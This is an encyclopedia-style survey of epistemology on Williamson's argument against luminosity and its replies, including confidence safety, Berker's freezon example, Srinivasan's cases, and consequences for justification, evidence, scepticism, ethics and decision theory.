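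## Degrees of confidence and beliefs that switch abruptly

If the woman on the cold morning cannot go on believing that she feels cold once the feeling has gone, then no nearby false belief makes her belief in case 5 unsafe. Williamson's second argument does not require such a false belief, because it concerns her *degree of confidence*, her readiness to rely on the proposition that she feels cold. Her confidence falls gradually all morning, so she is almost as confident in case 6 as in case 5, even if her belief and her feeling end together after case 5.

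### Almost believing something false

Suppose she knows in case 5 that she feels cold. She must then be fairly confident of it, and her confidence must have a reliable basis. A moment later, in case 6, she is almost as confident on almost the same basis, but she no longer feels cold, so her confidence is misplaced. Williamson concludes that her confidence in case 5 was not reliable enough for knowledge, even if it was just high enough for belief and her confidence in case 6 is just too low.

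The reasoning relies on a stricter version of safety:

Confidence safety is the principle that someone knows that p only if p is true in every sufficiently similar case in which they are at least almost as confident that p.

If the woman has no belief in case 6, that case is irrelevant to ordinary safety but still matters for confidence safety, because, as the morning is described, her confidence falls only slightly from one case to the next. This can be true at every step from dawn to noon without contradiction, since many slight falls can take her from certainty to no confidence at all. The margin claim therefore follows without a sorites premise. Srinivasan makes only the weaker assumption that someone with a certain level of confidence in one situation is disposed to have a similar level in a very similar one.

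A constitutive connection between feeling and belief can rule out case 6*, but it does not block this argument. In case 6, the woman can still come very close to believing that she feels cold, which is all the argument requires. A defender of luminosity would have to tie the feeling to degrees of confidence as well, so that her confidence could not stay high once the feeling had gone.

Stewart Cohen objects that confidence safety does not follow from ordinary safety unless one adds that a slight change in confidence never affects whether someone believes something, which is a sorites premise. Srinivasan agrees, but replies that Williamson never meant to derive confidence safety from ordinary safety. He offers it as his full account of the reliability that knowledge requires, so it has to be plausible in its own right. Larrauri Pertierra thinks Williamson's defenders can do without it by relying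 on dispositions to believe instead. But a constitutive connection threatens that kind of argument. Vanrie holds that nobody has yet produced a successful version of either argument.

Schwarz doubts that confidence fades in the way the argument assumes. He is quite sure that London is bigger than New York on one way of making "bigger" precise, and quite sure of the opposite on another, so it would be misleading to say that he half-believes that New York is bigger. Similarly, someone who feels slightly chilly may be sure that they feel cold on one way of making "cold" precise and sure that they don't on another. This describes hesitation that comes from vagueness well. But with a sharp threshold, such as Srinivasan's 100 units of cold, a person could still be unsure whether they were at 100 or 99, and that uncertainty would grow gradually as they approached the boundary.

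### Confidence in step with cold

Berker thinks that confidence safety is false, and he gives the cold morning a scale to show why. He measures the woman's feeling of cold in imaginary units that he calls *freezons*. She starts at +50 freezons at dawn and ends at −50 at noon. Her confidence that she feels cold falls in step, from 1 to 0, so that

level in freezons = 100 × confidence − 50.

Whenever her confidence that she feels cold is above 0.8, she believes that she feels cold, and she feels cold whenever her level is above 30 freezons. By the formula, her confidence is 0.8 at exactly 30 freezons, so the belief and the feeling end at the same moment.

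In case 5 she might be at 30.01 freezons with a confidence of 0.8001, and in case 6 at 29.99 freezons with a confidence of 0.7999. She feels cold and believes it in case 5, but does neither in case 6. Confidence safety implies that in case 5 she does not know that she feels cold, because she is almost as confident in case 6. Berker finds this absurd, because all morning she believes she feels cold exactly when she does, and he does not see how she could be more reliable.

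Berker doesn't claim people are like this. Confidence safety is a claim about knowledge in general, so one possible creature who knows without satisfying it would refute it. The example also doesn't depend on sharp thresholds. If "believes" and "feels cold" are both vague, her belief can taper off just as her feeling does. Berker admits it is unclear how anyone would measure freezons or compare them between people, but he thinks degrees of confidence are just as problematic.

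Other critics had the same reaction. Cohen points out that in the last cold case the woman only just feels cold and only just believes it, and he sees nothing misplaced about that. Ramachandran considered a similar case of "perfect calibration" and remarked that nobody could be more reliable. He did not rest his case on it, because such a person seemed too unlike the woman on the cold morning. Srinivasan, though she is on the other side, thinks this was a bad reason to give it up, because if confidence safety is a condition on all knowledge, it has to hold for unusual people too.

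### Glasses of water and rows of barns

Srinivasan argues that confidence can rise and fall with the facts without being perfectly reliable. She imagines Henry, who watches empty glasses fill with water. His confidence that a glass is at least half full always equals the percentage of the glass that is filled, and he believes it is at least half full once his confidence reaches 50%. His beliefs are therefore always correct. But he is 20% confident that a glass is at least half full when it is only a fifth full, which anyone can see is less than half, and he is only 80% confident when it is four-fifths full.

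Berker's subject has the same fault. She is not as reliable as possible, because at 0 freezons, far below the boundary of 30, she is still 50% confident that she feels cold. Berker could reply that she only needs to be reliable enough to know, so Srinivasan turns to someone with better judgement.

Henrietta watches full glasses drain. Her confidence that a glass is at least half empty stays near zero until the glass is almost half empty. It then climbs steeply, reaching 80% when the glass is exactly half empty and 100% soon afterwards. Her threshold for belief is 80%, so she too believes only truths, and she is never highly confident in obvious falsehoods. Confidence safety still implies that she does not know that the glass is at least half empty when it first becomes so.

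Srinivasan accepts this result because confidence is linked to action. When the glass is 49% empty, Henrietta is 79% confident of the falsehood that it is half empty, so she has some tendency to act on it. If she were making several separate decisions at that moment that depended on whether the glass was half empty, one would expect her to base some of them on the falsehood. Srinivasan thinks this undermines Henrietta's claim to know, a moment later, that the glass is half empty.

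Srinivasan's last example adapts the familiar fake-barn story. Mirra sees two rows of what look like barns in the distance, but only those in the front row are real. She believes something when she is at least 70% confident of it. She is 70% confident that the front row consists of barns and 69% confident that the back row does, so she has a true belief about the front row and no false belief about the back row. Srinivasan stipulates that Mirra reliably gets such cases right. Even so, it seems odd to say that Mirra knows the front row consists of barns when she so nearly believes the same of the fakes.

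Part of this oddness may come from a suspicion that the one-percentage-point difference is luck. If it were, Mirra could easily have believed that the fakes were barns, and ordinary safety would already explain why she doesn't know. If it isn't luck, it is less clear that she doesn't know. A vending machine that always accepts coins weighing 7.0 grams and always rejects coins weighing 6.9 is a good machine, although the two readings are close. The important difference between the machine and Mirra is that a rejected coin buys nothing, whereas her 69% confidence may still affect what she does. The example is therefore only as strong as Srinivasan's claim that people who almost believe something sometimes act on it.

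### Confidence that drops all at once

Suppose instead that the woman is certain that she feels cold until the last cold moment, and then has no confidence in it at all. In case 6 she would no longer be almost as confident as in case 5, so case 6 would not make her confidence in case 5 unsafe. Srinivasan grants that feeling cold would be luminous for such a creature. A drop smaller than from 1 to 0 would also be enough, provided that it comes exactly where the feeling ends, both on the actual morning and in very similar cases. Srinivasan denies that human beings are like this, since they would need very different levels of confidence in two situations that feel almost exactly alike.

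Berker draws a different lesson from this creature. Its confidence is perfectly reliable, but knowledge surely doesn't require perfect reliability, so some slightly less reliable creatures must also know whenever they feel cold. He imagines one whose confidence follows almost the same path but drops steeply and continuously instead of jumping. However steep the drop, the creature has almost the same confidence at two moments on either side of the boundary, perhaps a nanosecond apart. Confidence safety implies that it lacks knowledge at the earlier moment. Only a true jump avoids this result, and Berker warns that scepticism follows if knowledge requires one.

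He compares a reliable person to a warning light that turns red when a room gets too hot. No physical light changes colour exactly when the temperature crosses the limit, but people rightly rely on such lights. He asks why we should demand a jump from a reliable person when nobody demands one from a reliable light. He anticipates the reply that the light is unreliable just at the limit and reliable otherwise, but he would rather say that it is reliable enough the whole time, although it could be slightly better at the limit.

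Srinivasan replies that confidence safety doesn't require perfection for knowledge. Even Henry, who is a poor judge of glasses, often knows that a glass is at least half full. The same is true of Berker's own subject. Suppose that differences in confidence of up to five percentage points count as slight and larger ones don't. She then meets the condition at every level above 35 freezons and fails it only between 35 and 30. She can't have knowledge right up to the boundary, but Srinivasan suspects that only someone already attached to luminosity would object to this.

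The warning light fits her view better than Berker suggests. While the light is changing, it may glow a dull orange, and someone who looks at it then can't tell whether the temperature has passed the limit. The light is still reliable enough for its purpose, because it is easy to read at almost every other moment, but a single moment of this kind is enough to refute luminosity.

Berker himself accepts something similar about the weather. He imagines someone who spends the morning attending to whether the air outside feels colder than a certain temperature. Even if this person's confidence plunged at exactly the right moment, he says, it would be a "fortuitous accident". Human senses are inexact, so there must be very similar situations in which the confidence doesn't plunge at that moment. He thinks feelings may be different, because people don't use an inner sense to find out about them.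 How cold someone feels might be linked closely enough to how confident they are that they feel cold for the two to change together.

This raises the standard for the abrupt reply. A sudden drop in confidence doesn't help unless something also holds it in the right place.

### A noisy switch

A small calculation illustrates how hard it is to keep the drop in place if the woman has to detect how cold she feels. Suppose that she feels cold whenever her true level is above 30 freezons, and that her brain produces a reading of that level with a normally distributed random error. The standard deviation of the error is 2 freezons, a figure chosen only for illustration. If the reading is above a cut-off, she is certain that she feels cold. Otherwise she has no confidence that she does. Her confidence is therefore always 1 or 0, as the abrupt reply requires.

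The natural cut-off is also 30. At a true level of 29 she doesn't feel cold, but she believes she does if the reading is more than 1 freezon, or half a standard deviation, too high. The chance of this false belief is about 31%, and it rises to almost 50% just below the boundary. When she correctly believes at 30.1 that she feels cold, she could easily have had the same belief at 29.9, where it would be false. Her belief therefore fails *ordinary* safety, so the objection no longer depends on confidence safety.

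She could avoid most of these mistakes by being more cautious. To keep the chance of a false belief below 1% just under the boundary, she has to set the cut-off about 2.33 standard deviations above it, at roughly 34.7. But she then fails to believe that she feels cold in many cases where she does:

| True level in freezons | Feels cold? | Chance of belief, cut-off at 30 | Chance of belief, cut-off at 34.7 |
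|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | No | 31% | 0.2% |
| 31 | Yes | 69% | 3% |
| 33 | Yes | 93% | 20% |
| 34.7 | Yes | 99% | 50% |
| 39.4 | Yes | Almost 100% | 99% |

With the cautious cut-off, she is more likely than not to miss the feeling at every level between 30 and 34.7. If she warms at a constant rate from +50 to −50 over six hours, she spends about 17 minutes in that range.

No other cut-off solves both problems, because the chance that she believes she feels cold always changes smoothly with her true level. That chance is therefore almost the same just above the boundary as just below it. For her to know whenever she feels cold, it would have to be close to 100% on one side and close to zero on the other.

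More precise readings reduce the problem but don't remove it. If her feeling stayed constant long enough for her to average 100 independent readings, the standard deviation would fall from 2 to 0.2. The cautious cut-off would then be about 30.5, and she would spend less than two minutes between that cut-off and the boundary. Digital hardware avoids the problem because there is a gap between its voltages.

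The calculation assumes that the reading can differ from the feeling. A philosopher who believes in a constitutive connection may reply that an inner measurement of the woman's feeling can't go wrong, so the noise doesn't matter. But then the connection, rather than the abrupt drop, guarantees that her confidence ends in the right place.

### Confidence as the chance of relying on something

Both sides in this dispute appeal to degrees of confidence without defining them exactly. In *Losing confidence in luminosity*, Goldstein and Waxman (2020) propose that a person's confidence in a proposition is the objective chance that they rely on it across nearby possible worlds. Someone who relies on it in 80% of those worlds, weighted by their chances, has a confidence of 0.8. They model confidence on other dispositions, such as fragility, where one glass is more fragile than another if it breaks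 in a larger share of nearby possibilities.

On this definition, confidence can be zero even when credence is very high. In an example adapted from Williamson, Billy knows that a bag holds 99 red balls and 1 black one. For $1 he can buy a ticket that pays $1,000 if the ball drawn is black. His credence that it will be red is 0.99, but he buys the ticket, as he does in every nearby world. He never relies on the ball being red, so his confidence that it will be red is 0. If all 100 balls were red, he would never buy the ticket and his confidence would be 1.

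The definition also lets us check Srinivasan's claim that people who almost believe a falsehood have some tendency to act on it. Goldstein and Waxman say this doesn't follow, because someone may be fairly confident of a false proposition but rely on it only in the nearby worlds where it is true.

In these cases, however, Srinivasan seems to be right. If Berker's subject at the boundary is equally likely to be slightly colder or slightly warmer, as Goldstein and Waxman assume in their main model, she feels cold in half of the nearby worlds. But her confidence of 0.8 means that she relies on the claim that she feels cold in 80% of them. So in at least 30% of nearby worlds she relies on it when it is false. This is a good reason to doubt that she knows in case 5 that she feels cold, whether or not confidence safety holds for knowledge in general.

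### Ideal confidence and the boundary

Goldstein and Waxman next ask what pattern of confidence would be most reliable. They reject Berker's answer, that confidence rises and falls with the feeling, because it makes the woman rely on feeling cold in worlds where she doesn't. They reject the abrupt pattern for the same reason. If she only just feels cold and is certain that she does, she relies on feeling cold in every nearby world, including those where she doesn't.

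On this view, an ideally reliable person relies on the claim that they feel cold in all and only the nearby worlds where it is true. This pattern would also best serve their practical aims, since they would act on the truth in each world. Their confidence that they feel cold then equals the chance, across nearby worlds, that they do.

In freezons, suppose that worlds within 10 freezons of the woman's actual level are nearby and that all levels are equally probable. At a level of 33, the nearby levels run from 23 to 43. She feels cold in the part from 30 to 43, which is 13/20 of the range, so her ideal confidence is 0.65. The three patterns compare as follows:

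| Level in freezons | Feels cold? | Confidence in step with cold | Abrupt confidence | Ideal confidence for Goldstein and Waxman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Yes | 0.90 | 1 | 1 |
| 36 | Yes | 0.86 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 33 | Yes | 0.83 | 1 | 0.65 |
| 29 | No | 0.79 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 25 | No | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 20 | No | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |

The argument against luminosity needs only one more premise, that knowledge requires high confidence. If knowledge requires confidence above 0.8, an ideally reliable woman must be above 36 freezons to know that she feels cold. Between 30 and 36 she feels cold without knowing it. In general, if the boundary is at c, nearby worlds lie within distance d, and knowledge requires confidence above t, she knows only at levels above c + d(2t − 1), which is higher than c whenever t is greater than one half. The argument uses no safety principle.

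Assuming that all nearby levels are equally probable simplifies the calculation, but the problem doesn't depend on it. Suppose that colder worlds were much more probable, so that her ideal confidence that she felt cold was 0.9 when she only just did. If the chances change gradually, her ideal confidence would still be about 0.9 just below the boundary, where she would be highly confident that she felt cold when she didn't.

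### What happens to the safety principles

Goldstein and Waxman also use their ideal person to argue against confidence safety. They assume that an ideal person who is confident enough of a true proposition knows it. In the main model, the woman's ideal confidence that she feels cold is above one half exactly when she does feel cold. Confidence safety therefore fails if her confidence can be high enough for knowledge in one case and only slightly lower, but no more than one half, in another. For example, if knowledge requires confidence above 0.55 and a difference of 0.1 counts as slight, she can know that she feels cold when her confidence is 0.56, even though her confidence is only slightly lower, at 0.49, in a case where she doesn't feel cold.

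With a threshold of 0.8, this can't happen unless a difference of more than 0.3 counts as slight. Goldstein and Waxman accept that confidence safety can hold for some choices of these numbers. They find it implausible that it would hold for every mental state that changes gradually, let alone necessarily. But all this takes is that knowledge always requires a confidence well above one half, and a defender of Williamson might accept that. Their argument against confidence safety is therefore weaker than their argument against luminosity, which works for any threshold above one half.

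Ordinary safety still holds in their model. An ideally reliable person is never highly confident of a falsehood about whether they feel cold, so no nearby mistake of that kind can make their knowledge unsafe. Someone who finds ordinary safety plausible and confidence safety too strict can therefore still reject luminosity.

Defenders of luminosity might answer that the ideal woman at 33 freezons is at least *in a position to know* that she feels cold, because she could raise her confidence on the evidence she already has. Goldstein and Waxman reply that she would then stop being ideally reliable. It would be strange if she could gain knowledge by making her confidence less reliable.

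It is harder to explain why she doesn't already know at 33 freezons. Her confidence there is only 0.65, but she relies on feeling cold in exactly those nearby worlds where she feels cold, including her own. Her low confidence reflects how easily she could have stopped feeling cold, not any mistake she could easily have made. Denying her knowledge for this reason resembles the fault in strong safety, which would prevent people from knowing that a leaf is green if it could easily have been brown. Goldstein and Waxman understand nearness in terms of which worlds the person can't tell apart, and this excludes worlds where the leaf looks brown. But someone who relies on feeling cold in all the right worlds, and in none of the wrong ones, seems able to tell them apart.

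Goldstein and Waxman support the premise that knowledge requires confidence by pointing to its other uses. In one example, a blue bus hits Mary's car, and she knows only that one company owns 80% of the blue buses. In another, a green bus hits her car, two companies each own half the green buses, and a witness who is right 80% of the time identifies one of the companies. Her credence is 0.8 in both cases, but blaming the company seems acceptable only in the second. Goldstein and Waxman suggest that this is because she is ready to rely on the witness but not on the statistic. The example supports a link between knowledge and readiness to rely on something. It gives less support to measuring that readiness across worlds where such reliance would be a mistake, and the ideal woman at 33 freezons falls short of the required confidence only by that measure.

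## Consequences for evidence, justification and rationality

If Williamson is right, people are what he calls *cognitively homeless*, meaning that no substantial domain of facts is guaranteed to be open to them. As Berker points out, this applies to facts about what is going on in their own minds, what they mean by their words, what evidence they have and what it is rational for them to believe or do.

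Many theories depend on the assumption that people can always tell what their evidence is and what it supports, though few depend on a similar assumption about feeling cold.

### Internalism about justification

*Internalism* is the view that what a person is justified in believing depends only on what is accessible to them. Suppose Henrik has recently become a brain in a vat, and a computer gives him experiences just like his old ones. He believes he has hands. If justified beliefs must come from a reliable source, this belief is unjustified, because Henrik's vision is no longer reliable. Internalists object that Henrik can't discover what has happened to him and is reasoning as well as he ever did.

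They usually prefer a rule about evidence, such as that a person may believe something if and only if it is at least 70% probable on their evidence. Srinivasan (2013), in *The Fragile Estate*, argues that this rule is open to the same objection. Sandra tries to follow it when she considers whether the butler is guilty. The probability of his guilt on her evidence is 0.699, but she can't tell this apart from 0.7, so she concludes that he did it. Her belief is unjustified and, like Henrik, she is in no position to know this.

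The same thing can happen on the other side of the threshold. Suppose that the probability of the butler's guilt starts at 0.9 and falls very slowly as Sandra hears more testimony. At some point her belief is justified for the last time. If she then thinks that it is justified, she is disposed to think so a moment later, when it no longer is. Her thought that it is justified is therefore not safe, so she doesn't know that it is, and being justified is not luminous. But if justification depended only on facts she could always know, and she knew the rule connecting those facts to justification, she could have worked out that she was justified. So justification depends on something that is not always accessible to her. A more subjective standard would not help, for the reason Berker gave about rationality.

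Srinivasan concludes that internalists who accept Williamson's argument must either say that no facts are accessible enough to justify anything, so that nobody is ever justified, or admit that their rules don't differ in principle from those of their opponents.

An internalist could take an intermediate position and say that a person's justification depends on whichever facts are accessible to them at the time, without claiming that any kind of fact is always accessible. Some beliefs would then be justified. But people can't always tell whether a fact is accessible to them, so they could have justified beliefs without being able to know that they are justified. On this view, hidden facts still can't count against Henrik, but he can't always check whether his beliefs are justified.

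Other internalists hold that justification depends only on a person's mental states, whether or not the person can know about them. Williamson's argument doesn't contradict this view, but Srinivasan finds it hard to see why justification should depend only on inner states, such as seeming to see rain, if internalists don't claim special access to them.

### Evidence as knowledge

Williamson holds that a person's evidence is everything they know, and nothing else. If someone sees that it is raining, and so knows it, their evidence includes the fact that it is raining, whereas someone with a perfect hallucination of rain has at most the evidence that it seems to be raining.

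The traditional objection, which Smithies defends, assumes that people can always know what their evidence is. They can't always tell whether they are seeing rain or only seem to be, so their evidence would have to come from appearances.

Williamson rejects the demand that people always be able to know what their evidence is. If no nontrivial condition is luminous, no theory of evidence can meet this demand, so it is no special defect of his own theory, which equates evidence with knowledge, that people can't always know what they know. In his 2022 retrospective, he adds that philosophers who start from appearances usually assume an immediate awareness of them, which he regards as knowledge "turned inward and implausibly idealised".

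This answers an objection without proving that evidence is knowledge. Someone could accept that evidence is not luminous and still think it consists of appearances.

### The sceptic's assumption

A familiar argument for scepticism raises the same issue. The sceptic says that you have exactly the same evidence as a brain in a vat with experiences like yours. The brain's evidence isn't good enough for it to know that it has hands, so the sceptic concludes that yours isn't good enough for you to know that you do.

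The sceptic needs a reason to think that a brain in a vat has the same evidence as you, and the usual reason relies on luminosity. The assumption is that the brain can always know what its evidence is. If its evidence differed from yours, it could then notice that this was not the evidence of someone with hands, and infer that something had gone wrong. But a brain in a vat can't find that out, so the sceptic concludes that its evidence must be the same as yours.

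The cold morning example shows that the sceptic's reasoning can't be right in general. When the woman is in case 6, she can't rule out that she is in case 5. By that reasoning, her evidence must be the same in both, because otherwise she could use it to tell them apart. The same goes for every pair of neighbouring cases, so her evidence would have to be the same at noon as it was at dawn, when she was freezing.

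If evidence is knowledge, you and a brain in a vat have different evidence. You know that you have hands, which rules out your being a handless brain, but for all the brain knows, it is in your situation. Williamson represents this with a two-world model in which the good world (yours) is accessible from the bad one (the brain's), but not vice versa.

A sceptic could retreat to the claim that people can always detect *large* differences in their evidence. The cold morning example doesn't refute this, since the differences between neighbouring cases are small and can add up. The weaker claim is also enough to show that the brain's evidence is at least very similar to yours. Smithies mentions several philosophers, including Keith DeRose and John Hawthorne, who defend similar restricted guarantees, such as that people can always know about a condition when it obtains intensely or determinately.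 Such proposals are useful to the sceptic, although Williamson called them "a pointless compromise". To answer them, he has to rely on his theory of evidence, because the argument from gradual change doesn't refute them.

### Foundations for knowledge

According to one traditional kind of foundationalism, all knowledge rests on luminous states. Weatherson objected that it is an open question whether anyone has such states, even though it is settled that people know things. This objection applies even if Williamson's argument fails.

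A foundationalist could reverse this argument: people know things, and knowledge requires luminous foundations, so some states are luminous. This would be an odd way to settle a question about how brains work, though not to someone who was sure that knowledge had no other possible source. Fumerton comes close to this when he argues that there is no viable alternative to a foundation of truths about our internal states. Weatherson allows that our phenomenal states may be a small home, "perhaps just a small apartment with some afternoon sun".

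### Justification that a person can't use

Another way to save internalism is to require only justified belief instead of knowledge. Berker calls a condition *lustrous* if, whenever it obtains, one is in a position to justifiably believe that it does. A justified belief can be false, so it doesn't seem to need a margin for error. The woman in case 5 could then be justified in believing that she feels cold even though she can't know it.

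Smithies argues that this is not enough to favour appearances over facts about the world, because someone who sees rain is arguably also justified in believing that they see it. If appearances are special, it is because people can also justifiably believe that things don't appear a certain way when they don't, whereas someone who is hallucinating rain can't justifiably believe that they are hallucinating.

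Smithies calls a condition *strongly lustrous* if one is always in a position to believe justifiably that it obtains when it does, and that it doesn't obtain when it doesn't. He argues that justified beliefs about such a condition can never be false. Suppose someone justifiably believed that they felt cold when they didn't. If feeling cold is strongly lustrous, they would also be in a position to believe justifiably that they didn't feel cold. They could then justifiably believe a contradiction, which is implausible.

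Smithies then argues that these beliefs need a margin for error after all. Suppose you look at a patch in an exact shade, red-48, that you can tell from red-47 and red-49 side by side but not when you see them one after the other. If you judge that your experience is of red-48, you may be correct, but you would have judged the same of either neighbour. Smithies says that your belief is therefore not properly based on your experience, and so is not justified. In case 5 the evidence that the woman feels cold is the feeling itself. If she would be almost as confident in case 6, where she does not feel cold, her belief in case 5 is not properly based on that feeling either.

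Smithies then distinguishes having a justification for a belief (an *epistemic* position) from being able to use it (a *doxastic* position). Your experience of red-48 justifies the belief that it is of red-48, but you can't form the belief in a way that responds to the justification. He thinks Williamson's argument applies only to doxastic positions. Cases 5 and 6 are close in the sense that the woman treats them alike, but they are not close in the evidence they provide, because she has the evidence that she feels cold only in case 5. Someone without human limitations could respond to that difference.

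This defence requires the woman's justification for believing that she feels cold to disappear between two cases that feel almost exactly alike to her. Srinivasan denied that people's confidence could drop like that. Smithies can accept her point, because on his view the support for the belief drops, whatever happens to the woman's confidence. But Sandra might reasonably complain that a justification she cannot use is as far beyond her reach as the computer is beyond Henrik's.

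Smithies also has to explain why Henrik couldn't have an unusable justification for believing that he is in a vat. If he did, evidence from seeing things would be no worse than evidence from seeming to see them. Smithies replies that seeing depends on what causes an experience, and a demon could tamper with the causes in ways that even an ideal thinker would have no reason to suspect. Seeming to see doesn't depend on causes in this way. The reply is plausible, but it requires a line between what is hidden from human beings and what would be hidden from anyone, and part of the dispute with Williamson is about where to draw that line.

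### Justification as ignorance of one's ignorance

Sven Rosenkranz defends luminosity for justification by changing what justification is. In *Justification as Ignorance* (2021), he proposes that a person is justified in believing that p if and only if they are in no position to know that they are in no position to know that p. Writing J for "one is justified in believing" and K for "one is in a position to know", this is:

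Jp if and only if not-K(not-Kp).

Suppose you left your car in a car park fifteen minutes ago, and someone has just stolen it. You can't know that it is still there, since it isn't. But you aren't in a position to know that you can't know this, so by Rosenkranz's definition you are justified in believing that it is there.

Martin Smith gives an example of how such a justification could fade. You are standing in the street when a car approaches from a distance. You recognise the colour, then the make, then the bumper stickers, then the number plate. After two minutes it is obvious that this is either your own car or an almost perfect copy. You can now know that you are in no position to know that your car is where you left it, so you have lost your justification for believing it is there, and there was a last instant at which you had it.

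To show that you couldn't know you were justified at the last instant you were, the standard argument relies on the possibility that you falsely believe, just afterwards, that you are still justified. Rosenkranz argues that this is impossible if you are doing all you can to settle the question. Once your justification has gone, you are in a position to know that you can't know where your car is, and since you are doing all you can, you do know this. Believing yourself justified would amount to believing that you are in no position to know that you can't know where your car is, and you can't believe that if you already know it.

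Smith agrees that the standard argument fails here, but he offers another that needs no such false belief. He adds the premise that if you *don't* believe something at one moment, you could easily have failed to believe it a moment earlier, when the situation was almost the same. Now take the first instant at which you are no longer justified:

- If you believe at that instant that you are justified, your belief is false, so your belief an instant earlier was unsafe and you didn't know then that you were justified.
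- If you don't believe it at that instant, you could easily have failed to believe it an instant earlier. There is then a possible case in which you are justified but don't believe that you are, and so don't know it.

Either way, there is a case in which you are justified without knowing it, so justification is not luminous.

Smith's variant relies on the difference between infallibility and luminosity. Rosenkranz's definition may guarantee that a careful person never wrongly takes a belief to be justified, which is a good part of what internalists want, but it does not guarantee that the person will notice every justification they have. To block the variant, Rosenkranz would need another reason why a careful person could not stop believing an instant too soon.

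### Rules that people can't always tell they are breaking

Internalists often say that a rule is useless to someone who can't tell whether they are following it. In ethics, people make the same complaint about the rule that one ought to do whatever will have the best results, since nobody can foresee all the results. Srinivasan (2015), in *Normativity without Cartesian Privilege*, calls a rule *lucid* if a competent person who knows it can always know whether each possible action would conform to it. If there is no condition whose presence or absence people can always know, then no rule is lucid.

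She doesn't think this makes rules useless. One of her examples is the Passover rule of setting one more place than there will be guests. A guest may bring a friend or not turn up, so the host can't always know how many places to set, but it would be strange to say that nobody can follow the rule. Another example is the rule that people with lottery tickets should buy a Ferrari today if and only if their ticket will win tomorrow. They can never know what this rule requires, but they know that they will probably comply if they don't buy the car.

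The lottery example is less convincing than the Passover one because the ticket holders seem to be guided by a second rule, to do what will probably comply with the first. Srinivasan accepts something like this. She suggests that a rule can guide people in a situation if it is suitably related to another rule that is lucid there, though she leaves open what counts as suitable. The Passover example is enough for her main point, which is that internalists' own rules don't guide people if guidance requires lucidity, and their opponents' rules may guide people too if it doesn't.

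### Blame

Many philosophers also expect wrongdoing and blame to go together, at least for competent people who know the rules. Srinivasan describes Fred, who knows that he ought to give to the more effective of two charities. After thorough research, he chooses the wrong one because his evidence is misleading. Fred has not done what he ought to, but nobody would blame him.

The natural remedy, telling Fred to do what is best *according to his evidence*, still allows blameless violations, as Srinivasan argues in her earlier work with the case of Sanja. Sanja's evidence favours the Salvation Army over Oxfam, but so slightly that she can't know which charity it favours. After careful thought she gives to Oxfam, breaking the new rule as blamelessly as Fred broke the old one. A rule telling her to do what is *probably* best according to her evidence has the same problem, because she can't always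 know what that is either. So do rules that refer to a person's own beliefs or credences.

In cases like Sanja's, little is at stake. If the two charities are almost equally good on her evidence, her mistake is tiny by that standard. Such mistakes can be more serious when a rule sets a fixed threshold. If a juror ought to convict only when guilt is at least 95% probable, a juror who convicts at 94.9% may send someone to prison in violation of the rule.

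An internalist might therefore settle for a rule that people can follow knowingly except in boundary cases. Srinivasan doubts that even such a rule exists. She imagines a hypnotist who makes someone mistake a probability of 0.95 on their evidence, which is far from the threshold, for a low one. This is a good example of evidence that a person can't assess, but a weaker counterexample to the link between wrongdoing and blame, because that link covers only competent people and someone under hypnosis is arguably not competent.

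She also replies that how well people can follow a rule is an empirical question. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that people often know the world around them better than their own experience. If he is right, rules about the outside world might be easier to follow than rules about the mind.

Srinivasan prefers to loosen the connection between breaking a norm and deserving blame. Someone who forgets a promise to collect a friend from the airport may have an excuse, but the most important thing is that the friend was left stranded. This seems right about promises but is harder to accept about rationality, because people call someone rational or irrational largely to say how well they did with what they had.

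### Moral facts that nobody can know

The argument also applies to right and wrong. Suppose a woman is driving to meet a friend, as she promised, when she sees a stranger by the road. She ought to stop if the stranger is bleeding to death, but she may drive on if the stranger just has a slightly untidy collar. A long series of cases connects these two, each with a very slightly less urgent need than the one before. In the last case where she ought to stop, she would be disposed to believe that she ought to stop in the next case too, where that belief is false. So she can't know that she ought to stop in the last case where she ought to, however carefully she thinks.

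A more perceptive person might do better, but anyone whose moral judgement has limits will have some boundary case of their own. Srinivasan mentions that Jussi Suikkanen and Ralph Wedgwood have both discussed a consequence for ethics. If the argument is sound, there are moral truths that people can't know. This contradicts the view, associated with Michael Dummett, that every truth in a domain can be known.

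Unknowable moral facts are not especially surprising for moral realists, who think that moral facts hold independently of anyone's attitudes. They seem more of a problem for those who think that people's own attitudes *make* things right or wrong, because it is unclear how people could be ignorant of facts they had made themselves. But attitudes are not luminous either. If the woman is obliged to stop because she would disapprove of driving on, and her disapproval fades gradually along the series, then she may be unable to tell whether she still disapproves in the last case where she does. The unknowable moral fact would then be a fact about her own attitude.

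Srinivasan thinks the best hope for avoiding such facts is a stronger view, on which a person has a reason to do something if and only if careful deliberation would lead them to believe that they do. People could then find out their reasons by deliberating carefully, and nobody who did so would blamelessly act against them. She doubts that even this would make reasons luminous, because the argument from degrees of confidence still applies when reasons are constitutively connected to belief. The view also implies that a tyrant has strong reason to commit genocide if careful deliberation would lead him to believe that he does.

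## Decisions by agents unsure of their own credences

Decision theory also bases its recommendations on facts about the person who has to act: their credences, their *utilities* (numbers for how much they value each possible outcome) and the options open to them. Standard versions recommend the option with the highest *expected utility*, which is the average utility of the option's possible outcomes, weighted by how probable the person thinks each outcome is.

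People can be unsure of their credences, their preferences and their options. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Decision Theory without Luminosity*, point out that nobody can feel the difference between a credence of 0.523924357 and one of 0.523924358. Someone who thinks they want to lose weight more than they want a snack may be surprised to find themselves eating another cookie. They also describe John, who bends down to pick up a $100 bill, puts his back out and spends three days in hospital. John wrongly thought that picking up the money was one of his options.

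Decision theory still gives an answer, because it requires people to have credences, utilities and options but not to be certain what these are. But Isaacs and Levinstein argue that the standard answer is sometimes wrong.

### A bet that Jane has to lose

Jane has a credence of 1/2 that it will rain. Someone offers her a bet that pays $2 if it stays dry and costs her $1 if it rains. The expected gain is 50 cents, so she accepts, and then it rains. Her loss is just bad luck, because with the same credences, utilities and options she would have won on a dry day.

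Now suppose that Jane's credence in rain is 1/2, but she is only 50% sure that it is. Someone offers her a bet that pays $2 if her credence in rain is not 1/2 and loses her $1 if it is. By her own credences the expected gain is again 50 cents, so taking the bet maximizes her expected utility. But she loses $1 whatever the weather, because everyone with her credences has a credence of 1/2 in rain.

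Isaacs and Levinstein call a person's actual credences, utilities and options their *decision situation*. They propose Anti-Futility, the principle that a rational agent will not choose one option over another if, holding their decision situation fixed, the chosen option must lead to a worse outcome. This rules out Jane's second bet. The familiar rule against choosing an option that is worse in every possibility is weaker and permits the bet, because the bet wins in some of the possibilities Jane takes seriously, namely those where her credence in rain is not 1/2.

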